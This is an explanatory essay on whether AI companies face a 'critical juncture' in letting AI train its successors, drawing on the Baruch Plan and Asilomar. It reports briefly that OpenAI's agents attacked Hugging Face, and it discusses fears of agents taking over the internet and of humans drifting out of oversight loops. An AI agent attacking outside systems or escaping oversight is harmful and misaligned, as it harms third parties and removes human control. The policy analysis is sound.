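A juncture doesn't have to produce change. If leaders could have made a change, seriously considered it and then kept the old arrangement, their choice may have mattered just as much. But a tipping point, where pressure builds over decades until something gives way, doesn't qualify. Somebody might have prevented it at the last moment, but the danger had been growing steadily, and there was no short period when choices mattered far more than at other times. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend reconstructing the decisions step by step and asking which options the people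 involved really had.

They also describe how powerful people can replace many small choices with one. An economist had imagined drivers on an island settling which side of the road to use through countless accidents and individual choices, until so many used one side that everyone else joined them. In much of Europe, politicians made the choice instead. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it.

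### The choice between the quick and the dead

The UN's new Atomic Energy Commission first met on 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised American presidents since the First World War, presented the American plan. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", where "quick" means living. Success, he said, would bring a new life without fear. That spring, scientists including Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer had described the choice in much the same way in a book of essays, *One World or None*.

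Baruch therefore made all three claims that people now make about the singularity. He said that the outcome would be extreme, that people could still affect it, and that one decision would settle it.

He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity from the uranium mines onwards, and license and inspect the rest. *Baruch Plan*, an encyclopedia article, traces most of this to an American government report of March 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The plan was meant to make cheating easier to detect. Because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know at once that something was wrong, without having to work out what the plant was for.

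Baruch also wanted swift punishment for countries that broke the rules, and he insisted that none be able to escape it with a Security Council veto. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. The American plan would have had foreign inspectors survey Soviet uranium while the United States still had the only bombs, while the Soviet plan would have had the United States give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) adds that the Authority would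 have made decisions by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States could count on a majority. Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. The commission approved it in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The months after the war do look like a critical juncture, because only one country had the bomb and its government was offering, at least on paper, to give it up. But the option Baruch called peace may never have been available. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb. The delegates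 in New York could vote for the plan, but they couldn't make either government carry it out.

The plan also involved a series of decisions, although the speech had presented a single choice. Baruch expected the system to take effect in stages, and he wanted the Authority to keep revising the line between dangerous and harmless activities as knowledge improved. Even if everyone had agreed in 1946, they would have had to keep agreeing for years. The following week, The Spectator (1946) responded that there had been just enough room for one more great speech, and called for a factual study on which to base practical plans.

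### Eighty years of further decisions

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last no more than three or four years. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they saw international agreement as the only protection from the bigger bombs that an arms race would produce. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and within a few years both it and the United States had hydrogen bombs.

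A long series of agreements followed that were much more modest than Baruch's proposal. A 1963 treaty banned most kinds of nuclear test, a 1968 treaty was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and a 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

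Some of the most important decisions took only minutes. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov talked its captain out of firing it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, another Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. His judgement may have mattered as much as anything the delegates did in 1946, though nobody had told him beforehand that his choice would be historic.

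Baruch may have been wrong to say there was only one choice, since people rejected his plan, found other ways to limit the danger, and avoided destruction. Or he may have been right about the danger, and the world has been lucky. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) says his fearful prophecy proved all too accurate. That is a fair judgement of his warning that failure would make everyone "the slave of fear", but not of his warning about world destruction.

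The absence of a nuclear war since 1946 doesn't show which reading is right. If the risk had been 0.1 percent a year, the world would have had a 92 percent chance of avoiding one for the following eighty years. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 45 percent. Eighty years without a nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, even though the higher risk is ten times as great.

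But luck doesn't make the 1946 decision the only one that mattered. Suppose the risk was 1 percent a year and Baruch's plan would have removed it completely. Accepting the plan would have raised the chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years from 45 to 100 percent. Rejecting it but halving the risk from 1963 onwards would still have raised the chance to 61 percent. On these invented figures, Baruch's plan was the best opportunity anyone had, but people could still reduce the danger a great deal after missing it.

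### The biologists' pause

In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments needed safer laboratories and a few remained on hold. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American research, based official guidelines on these precautions in 1976. It began to relax them within a few years, as scientists found less danger than they had feared.

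The biologists never had to decide once and for all. They stopped, used the time well, and revised the rules as evidence came in. They also had advantages that AI companies lack. The field was small, nobody stood to lose billions by waiting, and scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their funding.

### Letting AI train its successors

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told The Guardian in December 2025 that people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He called this "the biggest decision" and said it might start a beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when people lost control.

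His dates soon began to look late. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. In May, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. The company's new research institute was also asking how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions. Such a drill is useful only if there will be a recognisable sign that the explosion has begun.

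There had been no alarm as AI took over the programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude, the company's AI system, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude was also very good at some narrow research tasks. Anthropic's best model sped up a small training program 52-fold on average, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

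People were still better at deciding what to work on. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the AI's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model's step was judged better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These figures favor the models because Anthropic deliberately picked researchers' mistakes. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

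Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Several leading companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Someone would also have to decide what would start a pause, what would end it, and who would judge. Anthropic expected to join such a pause, but thought that stopping alone would mostly change which company was in front.

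Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to check than compliance with Baruch's plan. His proposed Authority could have started by taking control of the world's uranium, but computer chips have countless ordinary uses, and Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Some commentators were skeptical of the proposal. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, Manton (2026) pointed out that a pause would be convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, said the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

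### From July to December

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month, and the attack helped to change Amodei's mind.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He didn't think a pause would have made sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compared learning about alignment from the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.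 He thought that by 2026 researchers could learn enough from an extra year or two to make a large difference.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress and then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access.

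On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. No layer limits how fast companies may develop AI or how much of the work they may give to AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

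The companies disagreed about how far recursive self-improvement had gone, and Google's own staff gave different accounts. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of it. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, as calling self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

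These statements don't quite contradict one another, because early signs needn't add up to a significant effect and the last statement may refer to newer models. But if a company's leaders can't easily say whether the process has begun, they may also find it hard to say when they decided to begin it.

OpenAI's figures for October were uneven too. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that the company's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users. OpenAI nevertheless aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, well within Kaplan's period. Such a system might still work under human direction, so setting this target isn't the same as making Kaplan's decision. But OpenAI has already chosen to build most of what it would need to carry out that decision.

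### Fourteen days, or ninety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) thinks the danger from AI depends on many choices about how companies train, test and restrain their models, as well as on whether they build them. He rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he opposes full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, and wants a law to prevent it.

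Amodei's main proposal is a waiting period. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggests 60 to 90 days between training a powerful new model and using it to develop a more advanced one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

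A waiting period would impose the kind of minimum generation time that Toby Ord described. Even if training and research took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. But people could keep using the older models for research while they waited.

Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and the dangerous level of capability. The 14-day waits would then total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12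 to 18 months, about as long as Amodei thinks researchers need.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

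Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. A year after he had described the biggest decision, he and his main competitors were still working out how to measure model capabilities.

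### Whether anyone has made the decision

No company has announced that it will let AI train its successors without people, and Amodei says AI can't do this yet. In that sense, nobody has made the decision Kaplan described. But companies have handed AI much of the work the decision was supposed to be about, and it is hard to find a moment when they chose to.

If Anthropic's managers had refused to let Claude write any more of the code in one month of 2025, they would have delayed the change by about a month. This resembles gradual change, in which choices come up regularly and the outcome depends on all of them together. Capoccia and Kelemen contrast this kind of change with a critical juncture.

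The argument that a distinct choice still lies ahead depends on the difference between AI doing most of the work of developing new models and AI doing all of it. While people pick the problems, judge the results and approve each new model, they can refuse to go on. Once people no longer do these things, a mistake in one generation of models might pass to the next without anyone noticing. Anthropic treats these as separate futures, and thinks the evidence so far points to one in which people still set the direction.

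People can leave the loop gradually even if the final step is a large one. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. A manager who approves a hundred of Claude's recommendations in an afternoon is still formally in the loop but may no longer be deciding very much.

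Approving large training runs may well be the last task people hand over to AI, since somebody has to agree to the cost. Kaplan's decision would then have a definite time and place, but it would come up again with every new model. Most of these approvals, including the most important one, would probably feel routine.

### What a law could change

A law could turn this drift into a distinct choice, as the keep-right rule did in Paris. Under Amodei's plan, a government agency could extend the waiting period. On a set date, it would have to decide whether a particular model was safe enough to help build the next one, and someone would be responsible for that decision. Because the agency would make this decision many times, it could learn from earlier ones.

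Congress has several other options. A draft bill of June 2026 would create binding duties for AI companies with revenues of at least $500 million. Hendrix (2026) discusses it with one of its sponsors in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until there are comprehensive regulations. None of these proposals is law.

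Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that judging models one at a time is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies might then carry on as before with official approval. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have power over it. Both objections apply to any attempt to create a decisive choice, because an agency that can stop a disaster by refusing approval can also permit one by mistake.

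Other critics doubt that Anthropic really wants the law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but asks what would happen to a company that failed the tests. He also says that outside evaluators aren't getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

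An American law would bind only companies under American jurisdiction. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies waited 60 to 90 days after each model and Chinese companies didn't, four models could take up 8 to 12 months, roughly the whole lead. Any lasting speed limit would therefore probably need China's agreement, much as Baruch's plan needed the Soviet Union's. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would require far less of China than Baruch's plan required of the Soviet Union, so China may be more likely to agree to it.
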